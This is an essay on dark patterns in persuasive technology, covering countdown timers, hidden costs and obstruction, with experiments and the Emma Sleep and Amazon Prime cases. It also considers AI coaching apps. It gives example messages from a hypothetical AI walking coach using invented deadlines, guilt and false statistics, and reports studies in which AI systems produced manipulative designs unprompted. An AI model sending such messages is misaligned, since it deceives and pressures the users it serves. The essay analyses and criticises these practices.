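# Dark Patterns and Undue Pressure in Persuasive Technology, and Safeguards Against Them in AI Systems

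## Persuasive technology, nudges and dark patterns

Persuasive technology is software or a physical device built to change what people believe or do. Examples include a watch that buzzes after its wearer has sat for an hour and a shopping site with a countdown clock above the basket. Much of it helps people do things they already want to do, such as take their medicine on time. Some of it uses designs that trick or pressure people, which researchers call dark patterns. For most of the field's history, designers chose every persuasive screen, light and sound in advance, but conversational AI systems produce their own words as they go.

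The psychologist B. J. Fogg named the field "captology", from "computers as persuasive technology", as a graduate student at Stanford in 1993, according to a profile in MIT Technology Review (2010). His 2003 book *Persuasive Technology* gives the standard definition of persuasive technology: "any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors". Fogg dates the earliest examples to the 1970s and 1980s. One was the Body Awareness Resource Network, a program that taught teenagers about smoking, drugs and exercise in the hope of changing their habits.

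For example, the company Vitality sold pill-bottle caps that glow and play music to remind people to take their medicine, with cues that grow stronger over time. Fogg told the magazine that the caps raised patients' compliance from 50 percent to between 80 and 90 percent. That would be a very large effect, and the claim deserves some caution because it comes from an interview with the field's founder.

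According to Fogg, a device is persuasive because a person intended it to change someone. In an earlier paper, *Persuasive Computers* (1998), he pointed out that a rainstorm gets people to buy umbrellas but doesn't persuade them, because nobody intended the rain. Computers have no intentions either, so the intention must come from people. It may come from the maker, as when a company designs a video game to teach children good health habits. It may come from the person who provides the device, as in Fogg's example of a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser and hopes he will become more organised. Or it may come from the user, who buys a calorie counter in order to eat less.

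Fogg also saw early that the same methods could be used for worse purposes. His paper gives the example of an installation program that seems to require registration with the company, then dials the company and passes on personal information. He proposed that all persuasive designs should at least avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein focused on how choices are presented rather than on devices. *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) opens with a fictional official, Carolyn, who runs the cafeterias for a city's schools. She finds that rearranging the food, without changing the menu, raises or lowers consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent, a figure invented for the example. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of how a choice is presented that predictably changes people's behaviour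 "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level therefore counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not.

Thaler and Sunstein reply to anyone who finds this meddlesome that no neutral arrangement exists. Something has to be at eye level, and even a random order will favour some dish. This is a good argument that Carolyn can't avoid influencing the children, but not that she will influence them well. She could use the same method to increase sales for whichever supplier offers her the most. Thaler and Sunstein therefore add the condition that the influence should aim to make choosers better off, as judged by themselves. Thaler's editorial *Nudge, not sludge* (2018) offers phone navigation as a model. The driver picks the destination, the app proposes routes, and the driver can ignore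 them. Thaler used the word "sludge" for nudging towards bad ends.

In July 2010 Harry Brignull, who works on user experience, wrote a short blog post, *Dark Patterns*, asking colleagues for examples of designs that trick people into doing things they would not otherwise have done. His list began with low-cost airlines that add insurance to the customer's basket unasked. It also included mailing lists that require a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. He wanted tricks found in otherwise respectable products rather than outright scams, which are clumsy and easy to spot. A dark pattern is a design that steers users by deception, pressure or obstruction, usually for the provider's benefit.

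The airline's insurance is uncomfortably close to a nudge, because the traveller can still refuse it, and refusing may take only a click. It differs from a nudge in that the airline gains and the design works best on travellers who don't notice it. Scholars disagree about exactly where this sort of influence becomes manipulation, but few would defend the insurance.

There is still no agreed term for these designs. In *A primer on design industry terminology*, a chapter of his later book, Brignull asks people to replace "dark pattern" with "deceptive pattern". When he works with lawyers he writes "deceptive or manipulative pattern", since not all of the designs deceive. Britain's competition authority prefers "harmful online choice architecture". "Dark pattern" survives partly because legislators adopted it. Brignull's biography on the Deceptive Patterns site lists the European Union's Digital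 Services Act and a Californian privacy law among the laws that draw on his concepts.

That chapter also loosens the definition, which matters for AI. The 2010 post described dark patterns as careful work by people with a solid grasp of psychology, but Brignull now allows that some are "just profitable accidents". For example, a writer might carelessly draft a subscription offer that leaves the recurring charge unclear. Revenue jumps and the business comes to depend on the money, perhaps without anyone there understanding why revenue rose.

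### Persuaders that write their own lines

An AI persuader is an AI system that tries to change what a person believes or does through text it generates. Unlike a web page, it has no fixed text to examine. A pre-ticked box is usually the same for everyone who loads the page, and an inspector can take a screenshot of it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) presents a tool that warns people about manipulation while they chat. It describes how conversational dark patterns form during the dialogue and can be tailored to the individual user. They also appear among helpful replies, so the user may not know beforehand which replies to suspect.

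A conversation also lets the system respond to objections. Walking past a poster about the benefits of exercise ends the matter, but a chatbot told that it is raining may suggest waiting for a dry half hour at eight, and one told about a sore knee may suggest a flatter route. Each objection gives the system information it can use to keep persuading. Someone who wants to be talked into a walk will welcome this, but someone who has already made up their mind may not.

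Fogg had already listed persistence and the ability to store and use huge volumes of data among computers' advantages over human persuaders. An AI persuader can also remember and use vaguer material than step counts, such as remarks made in conversation. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise app from Stanford University whose AI coach, Beebo, keeps a dated summary of each conversation and draws on those summaries in every later one. A remark in the first week about a father's heart attack could shape a message in the fourth. The coach might use it to suggest a gentler plan or to make the user feel bad.

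Another difference is that the system can act manipulatively without a designer having written the manipulative text. Zinke-Wehlmann, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* (2026), reviewed 28 studies and found reports of behaviour resembling dark patterns even where the designers had no malicious intent. The review suggests that training may reward manipulation indirectly, for instance by rewarding whatever keeps people engaged, or that the system may imitate manipulative writing in its training text. In one of the reviewed experiments, Krauß and colleagues gave ChatGPT neutral instructions to generate websites, and the results consistently contained at least one deceptive design, such as a hard-to-see way of opting out. No second reader checked how Zinke-Wehlmann categorised the studies, so the review is better evidence that such cases exist than of how common they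 are.

All this makes it harder to maintain that the intent behind persuasion always comes from people. The intent behind a coaching app as a whole certainly comes from its makers and the user who installed it, but there may be no human intent behind a single sentence from the coach. The closest older case is the careless subscription offer, although a person still wrote the words.

### Where the words come from

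A conversational system of this kind uses a language model, a program that developers have trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "I went for a", it assigns a high probability to "walk" and a very low one to "cathedral". To write a reply, it picks a likely word or piece of a word, adds it to the text, and predicts again until the reply is complete. Human writing contains plenty of scolding and plenty of sales copy with false deadlines, so the model learns to continue that sort of text too.

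A language model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then usually train a second program, called a reward model, to imitate those preferences so it can score answers no person has seen. Finally, they adjust the language model over many rounds to give answers that score well.

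The raters need some idea of what a good answer is, and AI companies publish documents that describe it. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, described OpenAI's rules for its models as guidelines for this feedback process. Anthropic uses a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in training its Claude models, and concedes in it that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Behaviour could fall short of such ideals because the training favours what raters prefer, and a rater may well prefer a rousing message without knowing that one of its claims is false.

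Often one company trains the model and another sells the walking app. The seller is the operator, the company that builds a product on an AI model and writes the model's standing instructions. The model receives these instructions with each conversation, and the user normally never sees them. An operator might tell a coach to be cheerful, keep messages short, leave medical questions to doctors and bring up the paid plan after two weeks. In Bloom, the researchers were the operator and used a 2024 model from OpenAI. One of their instructions has the model choose a conversational strategy, such as asking an open question or offering advice with permission, and another has it write a reply that follows the strategy.

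Standing instructions matter because an AI coach takes direction from others besides the person it is coaching. Anthropic describes itself, operators and end users as Claude's "principals". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The 2024 edition that Willison quoted gave the developer's message precedence over the user's when the two conflicted.

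### A coach for the evening walk

Researchers have already built and tested AI coaches to help people walk regularly. *SmartWalkCoach* (Zhang, Purwanto and colleagues, 2026) tested a phone companion that helps plan a route, sends prompts during the walk and reviews it afterwards. Twelve people each took two walks, one with information only and one with added encouragement, and reported more positive feelings with the encouragement. Because each person took only two walks, with researchers following at a distance, the study can't show whether people would still be walking months later.

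Bloom's trial was longer, lasting four weeks with 54 people. Beebo sends one message every morning, one every evening, and one fifteen minutes after each planned activity. If the user has not done the activity, that last message asks them to mark it complete or reschedule it.

Now take a day on which the user has not walked. The plan was twenty minutes at seven o'clock. It is a quarter past eight, the phone has recorded no walk, and the coach is about to send a message. Here are five that it might send:

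1. **A true reminder.** "You planned a twenty-minute walk for seven, and I don't see one recorded yet."
2. **An offer to plan tomorrow.** "If tonight isn't going to work, would you like to pick a time for tomorrow?"
3. **An invented deadline.** "Start before nine or your plan resets and you lose your progress."
4. **A guilt appeal.** "I've been here for you every evening, and you've let us both down again."
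5. **A false claim about other users.** "Nine out of ten people on your plan have already walked today."

Nothing in the app resets at nine, and the coach has no data on what other users did today. A language model can produce any of the five within seconds, and any of them might get the user to go for the walk. This user asked for help with the walk, unlike the airline's customer, who never wanted the insurance. The operator may also want the user to walk, and to pay for another month's subscription.

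Can the developers of such a coach stop it from sending the last three messages and still keep it useful to someone who would rather stay on the sofa?

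## False urgency and false scarcity

The coach's message about nine o'clock is an example of false urgency, a made-up or exaggerated reason to act now. False scarcity is a made-up or exaggerated claim that something is running out or that many other people want it. "Only two left" is false scarcity if the warehouse holds four hundred, but it is true and useful if the warehouse holds two. Likewise, a shop that says its sale ends on Sunday has given a true deadline if it raises its prices on Monday.

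Customers usually can't tell whether a claim of scarcity or urgency is true, because they can't see the seller's stock or know whether the offer will continue after the deadline.

False urgency can give people a false belief about what they will lose by waiting, and it can rush them into deciding with less thought. The difference matters because telling people tomorrow's real price corrects the false belief but doesn't help someone who needs twenty minutes to decide and has only seven.

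### What waiting costs

Suppose a lamp costs 80 today. A shopper could spend the evening looking in other shops, with a 40 percent chance of finding the same lamp for 60. If the search fails, the shopper comes back tomorrow and pays whatever the first shop is charging. If the price will still be 80, then waiting costs on average:

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 80 = 72

That is 8 less than buying now, so the shopper should wait. At worst, they wait an evening and pay the same 80 tomorrow.

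Now the shop adds a banner saying that the price goes back to 110 at midnight. It won't, but the shopper believes it, and the sum becomes:

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 110 = 90

Buying at 80 now looks better than waiting, so the shopper buys. They calculated correctly and didn't panic, but they relied on a false number from the shop. A careless shopper who never noticed the banner would have done better. The average loss of 8 doesn't appear on any receipt, and the shopper may be very happy with the lamp, since it's the one they wanted at the price they agreed to.

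A shopper who thinks the banner is probably a trick can still be right to buy, given what they know. If the probability that the price really will rise is *q*, waiting costs 72 + 18*q* on average, which is more than 80 whenever *q* is above 4/9, or about 44 percent. The same calculation applies to false scarcity, except that 110 becomes the cost of the next-best lamp once this one has sold out.

The banner also adds risk. Without it, the shopper who waits pays 60 or 80; with it, they expect to pay 60 or 110. Many people will give up a possible saving to avoid the second gamble. The economist Zizzo (2019) thinks this explains most of the effect of time-limited offers. Drawing on laboratory experiments with Robert Sugden and Mengjie Wang, Zizzo argues that when such offers work, they deter people from comparing offers, and that risk aversion amplifies the effect.

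Zizzo reports that people needed enough time to reflect before they concluded that the "safe" deal was the better one, so a seller whose offer is too short and pushy may put them off. If limited-time offers worked by stopping people from thinking, very short deadlines should instead be the most effective. The false belief seems to matter more than the rush, although Zizzo warns against applying laboratory results too directly to real markets, and someone choosing a mattress at midnight while a baby cries in the next room may well be less reflective than a volunteer in an experiment.

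### Do countdown timers work?

Tiemessen (2022), in *The Time is Ticking*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, tested whether 60 countdown timers on live shopping websites were genuine and found that at least 27 were not. Eight restarted when Tiemessen reloaded the page or cleared the browser's cookies. For another eighteen, Tiemessen returned a week or two later and found the same deal, or a fresh countdown to it. One mattress seller had kept its special offer and changed only the name of the sale, from "Extended Presidents Day Sale" to "March Mattress Sale".

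The shortest timers were fake most often. Six of the eight with under two hours left were fake, compared with five of the fifteen with more than a day left. These are small numbers, and some of the other timers may have been fake in ways that Tiemessen couldn't detect. Taken at face value, the count implies at most a 55 percent chance that a timer is genuine. The lamp buyer would buy at any chance above 44 percent, so even a shopper who knew about all these fakes might give in.

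Because Tiemessen built the sample by looking for timers, it can't show how many shops use them. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues sampled more broadly for *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), crawling about 11,000 shopping websites. Shops change their pages all the time, so those results are now out of date. When Tiemessen checked 59 sites where the crawl had found timers, only seven still had one.

Tiemessen then tested what a fake timer does to buyers. The 245 participants visited an invented online shop and chose an office chair, using a pretend work budget of $300. They had two nearly identical chairs to choose from, one black and one grey, both priced at $260. Tiemessen split the participants at random into three groups:

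| What the participants saw | Participants | Chose the grey chair |
|---|---|---|
| Both chairs at $260, no offer | 75 | 17.3% |
| Grey chair marked down from $320 to $260 | 91 | 56.0% |
| The same markdown, with a seven-minute countdown that restarted on every page load | 79 | 45.6% |

The markdown had a large effect, even though the grey chair cost the same in all three groups. Fewer people chose the chair when the markdown came with a timer, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the timer's effect, calculated from these counts, runs from about 25 percentage points fewer buyers to about 5 points more. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but a modest increase or a fairly large decrease is possible.

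None of the participants who saw the timer gave it as a reason for choosing the grey chair. Five said they picked the black one because the offer looked fake or "sketchy". In the conference version of the study, *The Time is Ticking* (2023), some participants also described deceptive timers as manipulative, immoral and unethical.

The experiment has a serious limitation, though. Everyone had to buy one of two chairs from one shop, so nobody could look elsewhere or come back tomorrow, which are the choices a false deadline interferes with. The lamp shopper, for example, was deciding whether to wait. Tiemessen had also planned to measure whether the timer made people buy faster, but technical faults spoiled the timing data. The experiment shows only that a timer does little to make one chair more attractive than another.

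Other research on time limits is mixed. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz found no effect from a countdown timer in a controlled test. The marketing researchers Mukherjee, Lee and Gershoff found in five studies that limited-time offers can reduce sales, according to Delve's *Limited-time offers are limits on free will*. However, Tiemessen cites an experiment by Hyuksoo Kim and colleagues in which a timer increased people's stated intention to buy. Earlier work summarised in *When Do Limited Time Offers Work?* found that people tend to rate a product more highly when the offer is restricted, because they take the restriction as a sign that the deal is valuable.

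A limit might backfire for at least two reasons. People may resist when they feel it restricts their freedom to choose, a response psychologists call reactance. They may also recognise the sales technique. Researchers interviewed for the American Marketing Association's *Limited time offers are a marketing mainstay but online consumers aren't interested* (2023) predicted that a time limit on an online offer makes shoppers more aware that somebody is trying to persuade them.

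So controlled tests of timers often find little or no effect, and sometimes a negative one. Why do so many shops use them?

Online shops use countdown timers partly because the timers cost almost nothing. The app store of the e-commerce company Shopify has ready-made timers that a shop owner can add to a page. A large shop can also profit from an effect too small for an experiment with 245 people to detect. If a timer produces one extra sale for every thousand visits, a website with 4.9 million visits gains 4,900 sales, which bring in about 2.7 million dollars at 550 dollars each.

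A shop's own tests may also miss the damage. Shops commonly show two versions of a page to different visitors and keep whichever gets more clicks or purchases. These tests record the sale on the day, but not the customer who finds the same offer running a week later and feels cheated. That should worry a grocer, whose customers come back every week, though it may not worry a company whose customers need its product once every seven or eight years.

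### The Emma Sleep case

Emma Sleep sells mattresses online in more than thirty countries, and courts in Australia and Britain have both heard cases about its countdown timers. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Emma Sleep GmbH (Penalty)* (2026), Justice Hill ordered two Emma companies to pay a total of A$15 million for false claims about discounts and deadlines between June 2020 and March 2023. The companies admitted that some countdowns reached zero and then reset during a sale. At other times, the sale ended but the same or a similar discount continued.

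Emma's internal documents included an "Urgency Tactics Summary" from April 2020. Justice Hill accepted that the company had carefully tested the size of its discounts and the form of its messages about time to earn more. The judge inferred that a substantial number of customers had bought because of the false claims, while accepting that nobody could identify them. This is evidence that the sales pages worked, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the timers, because nearly every product also carried a false discount, and in Tiemessen's experiment the discount accounted for the whole effect.

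When the Australian regulator first asked about the timers, Emma replied that they encouraged customers "to remember to complete their purchases". If so, a countdown would be similar to the coach's first message, the plain reminder about the seven o'clock walk. But Justice Hill found that the company's internal discussions didn't support this explanation. A reminder also doesn't need a deadline, real or false.

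Emma's lawyers argued for a penalty of only A$2 million, partly because nobody had established any harm. Customers had got the mattress they expected at the price they expected, and reviewers liked the mattresses. Justice Hill agreed that this made the case less serious than one about a bad product, but held that customers had still lost the chance to choose differently with accurate information. That loss does not appear in the accounts.

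In Britain, Emma settled the part of the case about urgency. The High Court's *Consent Order* (2026), dated 22 May, records Emma's admission that it followed each limited-time discount and its timer with the same or a very similar offer. For two long stretches between January 2022 and March 2024, Emma had a "limited-time" discount every day. These admissions don't include resetting timers, although *Misleading sales practices*, an account of the case by the law firm Gowling WLG, lists timers that restarted on a page refresh among the concerns of the regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

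The company also admitted to 55 false "High Demand" messages. One told visitors that people had viewed a single mattress 6,458 times in the past 24 hours. Emma sold seven of them that day and had plenty in stock. On one version of the website, two visits were enough to trigger such a message.

The 6,458 views may well have been accurate, but the figure misled people by suggesting that they had to hurry, when seven sales were never going to use up the stock. A coach could mislead its user in the same way by announcing that ten thousand people opened the app today, so that the user thinks they all went for a walk.

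The order requires Emma's timers to end when the promotion ends and to state clearly what will change at that point. Emma can't use a timer if it will offer a substantially similar promotion on the same product within 28 days of the countdown ending, or 21 days for a Black Friday sale. Directors could go to prison if the company disobeys. Emma Sleep (2026) says it made these changes years before the order, although the conduct it admitted runs to March 2024.

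Lewis Silkin's *UK consumer law revolution* (2026), a commentary by another law firm, praises the order for drawing "a clear line between legitimate promotional pressure and unlawful manipulation". The line is clear but a little arbitrary. A shop that brings its offer back on the 29th day obeys the rule and may still have fooled people. If surplus stock arrives unexpectedly on the 20th day, a shop that has told no lie must still delay its sale or break the rule. These drawbacks seem acceptable because anyone with the shop's records can check whether it complied.

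The other part of the British case went to trial and concerned "was/now" prices, such as "was £1,000, now £500". The CMA wanted Emma to make at least one sale at the higher price for every two at the lower price, with some exceptions. In the High Court's *Competition and Markets Authority v Emma Matratzen GmbH & ors* (2026), decided on 30 July, Mr Justice Richards refused to impose this ratio.

In the judge's example, Emma offers a mattress at £1,000 for three months, honestly believing that this is a realistic price. It doesn't know that a competitor is selling a similar one for £800, and it sells none. It then cuts the price to £750 and sells a hundred on the first day. By the CMA's test, Emma has misled all hundred buyers, but the judge thought they could reasonably feel they had got a good deal. Whether the old price was genuine depends partly on whether the seller believed it could sell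 at that price, which a ratio of sales doesn't measure. The answer might be different if the mattress were still on offer at "£1,000 £750" many weeks later.

The ruling did not fully clear Emma, which admitted several misleading uses of "was" prices. The judge left the terms of any further order for a later hearing. According to CMS's *CMA put to bed on price discounting*, the regulator has also had to withdraw its guidance to other mattress sellers.

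A fixed number can be acceptable for timers but not for old prices because a countdown commits the seller to something definite. After Sunday, the offer has either ended or it hasn't, and the seller controls which. A "was" price implies something vaguer about what the mattress could realistically have sold for, and evidence about that can conflict. The comparison is limited, however, because Emma agreed to the 28-day rule, so no judge has had to decide whether to impose it on a company that was fighting it.

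The coach's claim that the app resets the plan at nine o'clock is one of the easier claims to check. Software could compare it with the app's own records before the message goes out.

The July judgment also helps explain why a mattress seller would want timers. The judge found that a good proportion of Emma's customers could simply put off buying and that its urgency messages were a response to this, but did not say the response was acceptable. The sales figures are consistent with this. Between December 2022 and August 2023, Emma offered its Premium mattress at full price about 59 percent of the time but made only 1.5 percent of its sales at that price. People waited for the discount, which gives a seller a strong reason to tell them that waiting will cost them money.

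### When the deadline is real

Suppose the lamp shop is telling the truth and the price does go up to 110 at midnight, but only because the owner wants to hurry people along. The shopper's second calculation is now correct, and they should buy at 80. Nobody has deceived them. Hiding the deadline would be worse for the shopper, who would go home, search for an hour, and find the lamp at 110 the next day.

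A genuine deadline can be acceptable even if it exists only to create pressure, though some people will still feel that there is something wrong with it. Shops can choose their prices, a sale has to end at some point, and a future price rise, unlike a guilt trip, bears directly on whether to buy now. The length of the deadline seems more important than the motive behind it. A week leaves time to look in other shops and talk it over with someone. Even if everything the seller says is true, allowing only seven minutes so that customers can't check whether the deal is any good is undue pressure.

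The order against Emma bars flashing text and other design features that convey an unwarranted sense of urgency, even when the deadline is real. A line of plain text with the closing date gives shoppers all the information they need to decide.

A streak is a harder case. Many apps count how many days in a row a user has done something, and reset the count to zero after a missed day. Suppose the walking coach has this feature, and at a quarter past eight the user has walked on each of the last 23 days but not yet today. The coach could truthfully write, "Walk before midnight or you lose your 23-day streak."

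Telling the user that their streak ends at midnight would still be quite different from telling them that it will rain from nine o'clock. The rain is coming whatever the operator does, and it makes a later walk worse. The streak ends at midnight only because the company wrote the rule that way, and the company could easily change it. Missing a day also does very little to the user's health. If the coach writes "you'll lose all your progress", it is deceiving the user again, since they keep the benefit of 23 days of walking.

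A lot depends on who wanted the streak. Some people ask for one because they know they will talk themselves out of a walk on a wet evening, and they want to feel bad about skipping it. For them, the midnight deadline is part of the help they signed up for. Another user may never have asked for a streak, and may have one because the operator found that people with long streaks keep paying. The deadline is real for that user, but the operator decided that missing it should feel bad.

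Even the first user might have a sore knee one night, and walking to save the count could leave them unable to walk for a week. An honest coach would tell them that the count resets at midnight and that resting tonight won't undo the last 23 days of walking.

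## Deception and obstruction

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, and false urgency is one form of it. The simplest method is a false statement, such as the coach's made-up count of other users who have already walked today.

A presentation can mislead users without containing a false statement, as when Emma showed 6,458 views for a mattress that had sold seven units. An omission can also mislead. Suppose a user asks whether the paid plan includes evening reminders, and the coach truthfully says it does but doesn't mention that the free version includes them too. The user then pays for something they already had.

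An omission is deceptive when people have good reason to expect the information and would probably have chosen differently with it. For example, someone who asks an adviser for the cheapest way to get reminders has good reason to expect to hear about a free option. Customers don't expect a shoe shop to tell them that the shop across the road is cheaper, so leaving that out isn't deceptive.

### How common deceptive designs work

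Hidden costs work because the buyer learns of them late. Suppose one website sells a concert ticket for $40 and another sells the same ticket for $48 with no fees. The buyer picks the first, chooses a seat, enters their name, address and card details, and then finds a $12 booking fee on the last page, which brings the total to $52. Switching would save $4 but means starting again on the other site, so a buyer who would pay $5 to avoid that is right to stay. The buyer knows the full price by the time they pay, but they chose the site while falsely believing it was cheaper.

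Trick wording gets people to give an answer they don't mean. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a presentation of experiments run with Jamie Luguri, Strahilevitz gives the example of asking people whether they would "prefer not to decline" a free service. "Not" and "decline" cancel out, so "yes" means signing up. Someone who wants to decline but reads quickly may see "decline" and click "yes".

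People check a basket by looking for what they ordered and moving on once they find it, and a shop that slips in an extra item takes advantage of this. Adding 3 for insurance hardly changes the total on a flight that costs 90. The shop may list the insurance plainly, but the customer still believes the basket holds only what they put there.

Disguised advertising hides who is behind a recommendation. Readers usually allow for the fact that a shoe company will praise its own shoes. Suppose half of all walking shoes are good, and an independent reviewer praises 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. After reading such praise, the reader should put the chance that the shoes are good at:

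0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If a reader thinks a pair of shoes has a 50 percent chance of being good, praise from a paid reviewer who praises every shoe should not change that estimate. But a reader who mistakes the paid review for an independent one will raise it to 80 percent. The review can mislead the reader even if everything it says about the shoes is true, because the reader's false belief is about the reviewer.

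### Obstruction and preselected defaults

Obstruction means making an option harder to find or carry out than necessary, and it works even on people who believe nothing false. A gym member who has to cancel by post may know exactly what the membership costs and how long ago they last went, but still not cancel because they don't have a stamp. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019, early draft) uses the term "roach motel" for a service that takes a click or two to join and a phone call or a letter to leave.

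A preselected default is an option that applies unless the person changes it. The same draft describes the page that the electronics retailer Best Buy showed in July 2019 to people who had clicked "unsubscribe" in a marketing email. The page offered three options, and Best Buy had preselected the one for receiving all its marketing emails. Anyone who clicked "submit" without changing the selection stayed on the list. Some of them presumably thought they had unsubscribed, and for them the page was deceptive. But a default can also affect people who understand it and can't be bothered to change it.

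Strahilevitz sorts dark patterns by how often they amount to fraud. Hidden information, disguised advertisements, trick questions and items added to a basket usually amount to fraud, unpopular defaults sometimes do, and obstruction rarely or never does. A law against false and misleading claims would therefore not cover most obstruction.

Obstruction and deception both make people's choices a poor guide to what they want. When a gym accepts cancellations only by mail, its paying members include people who want to leave but haven't sent the letter, as well as people who like the gym. Similarly, some of an airline's insurance customers wanted cover, while others didn't notice they were buying it. The two problems need different remedies. Accurate information corrects a false belief, but a gym member who already knows how to cancel needs an easier way to do it.

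### The Luguri and Strahilevitz experiments

Luguri and Strahilevitz tested such designs on large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census. In the first experiment, participants spent about ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy. The researchers then claimed to have calculated that participants were especially concerned about privacy, and to have identified them from their IP address, phone number and other details. They also said they had signed participants up for an identity theft protection plan, with a free trial followed by a monthly fee. None of this was true, and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

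The experiment varied what people had to do to get out of the plan:

| | Control | Mild dark patterns | Aggressive dark patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| To refuse | Choose "decline" | Choose "Other options" instead of a recommended "Accept and Continue", then state that they do not wish to protect their data or credit history | The same two steps, then three screens of text with ten-second timers, then a confirmation |
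| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Quit the survey | not reported | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

Counting drop-outs as refusals makes sense because closing the window is one way of saying no. The final confirmation was also a small trick, because "Yes" confirmed the refusal and "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan. Somebody trying to cancel the plan could easily click the wrong one.

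About 13 percent of people shown the aggressive version expressed anger, compared with 6 percent in each of the other groups, and the group's worse mood came entirely from people who had refused. The mild version more than doubled acceptance with no meaningful backlash, so a company that watches for complaints would have had no reason to drop it.

Luguri and Strahilevitz propose a legal test based on this kind of experiment, under which the law should treat a design as unlawful if it more than doubles acceptance compared with a neutral one. Out of every hundred people, 11 accepted the plain offer and 26 accepted the mild version, so at least 15 of those 26, or 58 percent, accepted because of the design. Any one customer who accepted the mild version therefore more likely than not did so because of the design. In general, if *a* is the neutral rate and *b* the rate with the design, the share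 is (*b* − *a*)/*b*, which is above one half whenever *b* is more than twice *a*.

The mild version combined a recommendation, an extra screen and a loaded statement, so the first experiment couldn't show which of these mattered. The second, with 3,777 people, separated their effects by showing each person between zero and three dark patterns in random combinations. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective. In the hidden-information version, the offer was "free of charge" with an asterisk, and the price appeared in small grey print at the bottom of the page.

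The countdown that had no effect was part of a false scarcity claim that only three trial memberships were left and that the offer would expire in 60 seconds. As in Tiemessen's experiment, nobody could shop around.

Half the participants also got the double-negative question after making their choice. Of those, 33.4 percent answered "yes" and so accepted the plan, but only half of the people who accepted it said afterwards that they had, and the rest had signed up without knowing.

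Luguri and Strahilevitz also varied the monthly price after the free trial. The acceptance rate was 19.8 percent at $8.99 and 17.3 percent at $38.99, a difference small enough to be chance. If everyone who accepted had paid for one month, every hundred people who received the offer would have brought in about $178 at the low price and $675 at the high one. Sellers with effective dark patterns therefore seem to have little reason to keep prices low.

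However, nobody in these experiments paid anything, and 73.7 percent of participants in the second experiment said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month. Strahilevitz thinks that figure probably far overstates how many would. This is plausible, since companies make much of their money on free trials from people who forget to cancel. People in the hidden-information group were in a better mood than the control group. They thought they had been offered something free, and the first bill would have come a month later.

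### Cookie banners on real websites

A field experiment gives a better idea of how these designs affect people's everyday browsing. In the preliminary paper *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) studied the banners that ask visitors to accept cookies, the small files that websites use to track them. Participants installed a browser extension that showed them one of six banner designs at random and, where it could, applied their choices on the real website. They first visited a set list of sites and then browsed as they liked for a week.

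With a neutral banner, people accepted all cookies 62 percent of the time on the listed sites and 55 percent in their own browsing. Moving the "reject all" button one click away from the main banner cut the probability of rejecting by 17.1 percent on the listed sites and 9.4 percent in people's own browsing. Purely visual changes had much smaller effects. Putting "accept all" first raised acceptance by 2 to 3.3 percent, and greying out the other options raised it by less than 2 percent.

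One extra click mattered more than colour or order, which supports the finding that obstruction works. The effects are far smaller than in the identity theft experiments, perhaps because each banner changed only one thing and people have had years of practice with cookie banners. Frequency made little difference, as a group that saw 76 percent more banners than another made much the same choices.

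The results also show a weakness in the doubling test. If 55 percent of people accept a neutral banner, no design can more than double that rate, so no banner could fail the test. Luguri and Strahilevitz acknowledge that their test misses some bad designs and would also weigh the circumstances more broadly.

Cookie banners also mislead people about what closing them does. Sixty percent of the participants believed that closing a banner with the "x" rejects all cookies, but in the experiment it left the website's existing settings unchanged. A person who closes the banner because the "reject" button is too much trouble may think they have refused cookies.

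### Who is vulnerable

Luguri and Strahilevitz found that dark patterns had a larger effect on people with less education. In their second experiment, dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2 to 17.8 percent among people with at most a high school diploma, and from 17.8 to 22 percent among people with a university degree. The less educated group was the most cautious to begin with. Dark patterns narrowed its gap with the graduates from 10.6 to 4.2 percentage points, though it still accepted less often.

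*Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found much less difference between groups. The researchers offered people a financial product on a fictitious trading platform and tested shaming language, visual emphasis on the preferred option, and obstruction. People of every kind were susceptible, and income, education and age made little difference. The designs, product and setting all differed from those in the American experiments, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The paper also cites earlier work on biases in decision-making, which found more variation among the most educated people than between them and the least educated.

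On this evidence, if the operator of a coaching app used age or schooling to decide which users needed extra protection, it would miss many vulnerable users.

When the platform also required people who wanted the product to pay on the spot, fewer completed the purchase. Zac and colleagues conclude that dark patterns are most dangerous where a company already holds the customer's card details and a single click completes the purchase. An inconvenience can protect people if it comes before they spend money rather than when they try to stop spending it.

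### The Amazon Prime case

In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership scheme. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent and had knowingly made cancelling difficult. Amazon settled in September 2025, two days after opening arguments began at the trial. According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), neither the company nor the two executives sued with it admitted guilt, and Amazon maintained that it worked "incredibly hard" to make joining and cancelling simple.

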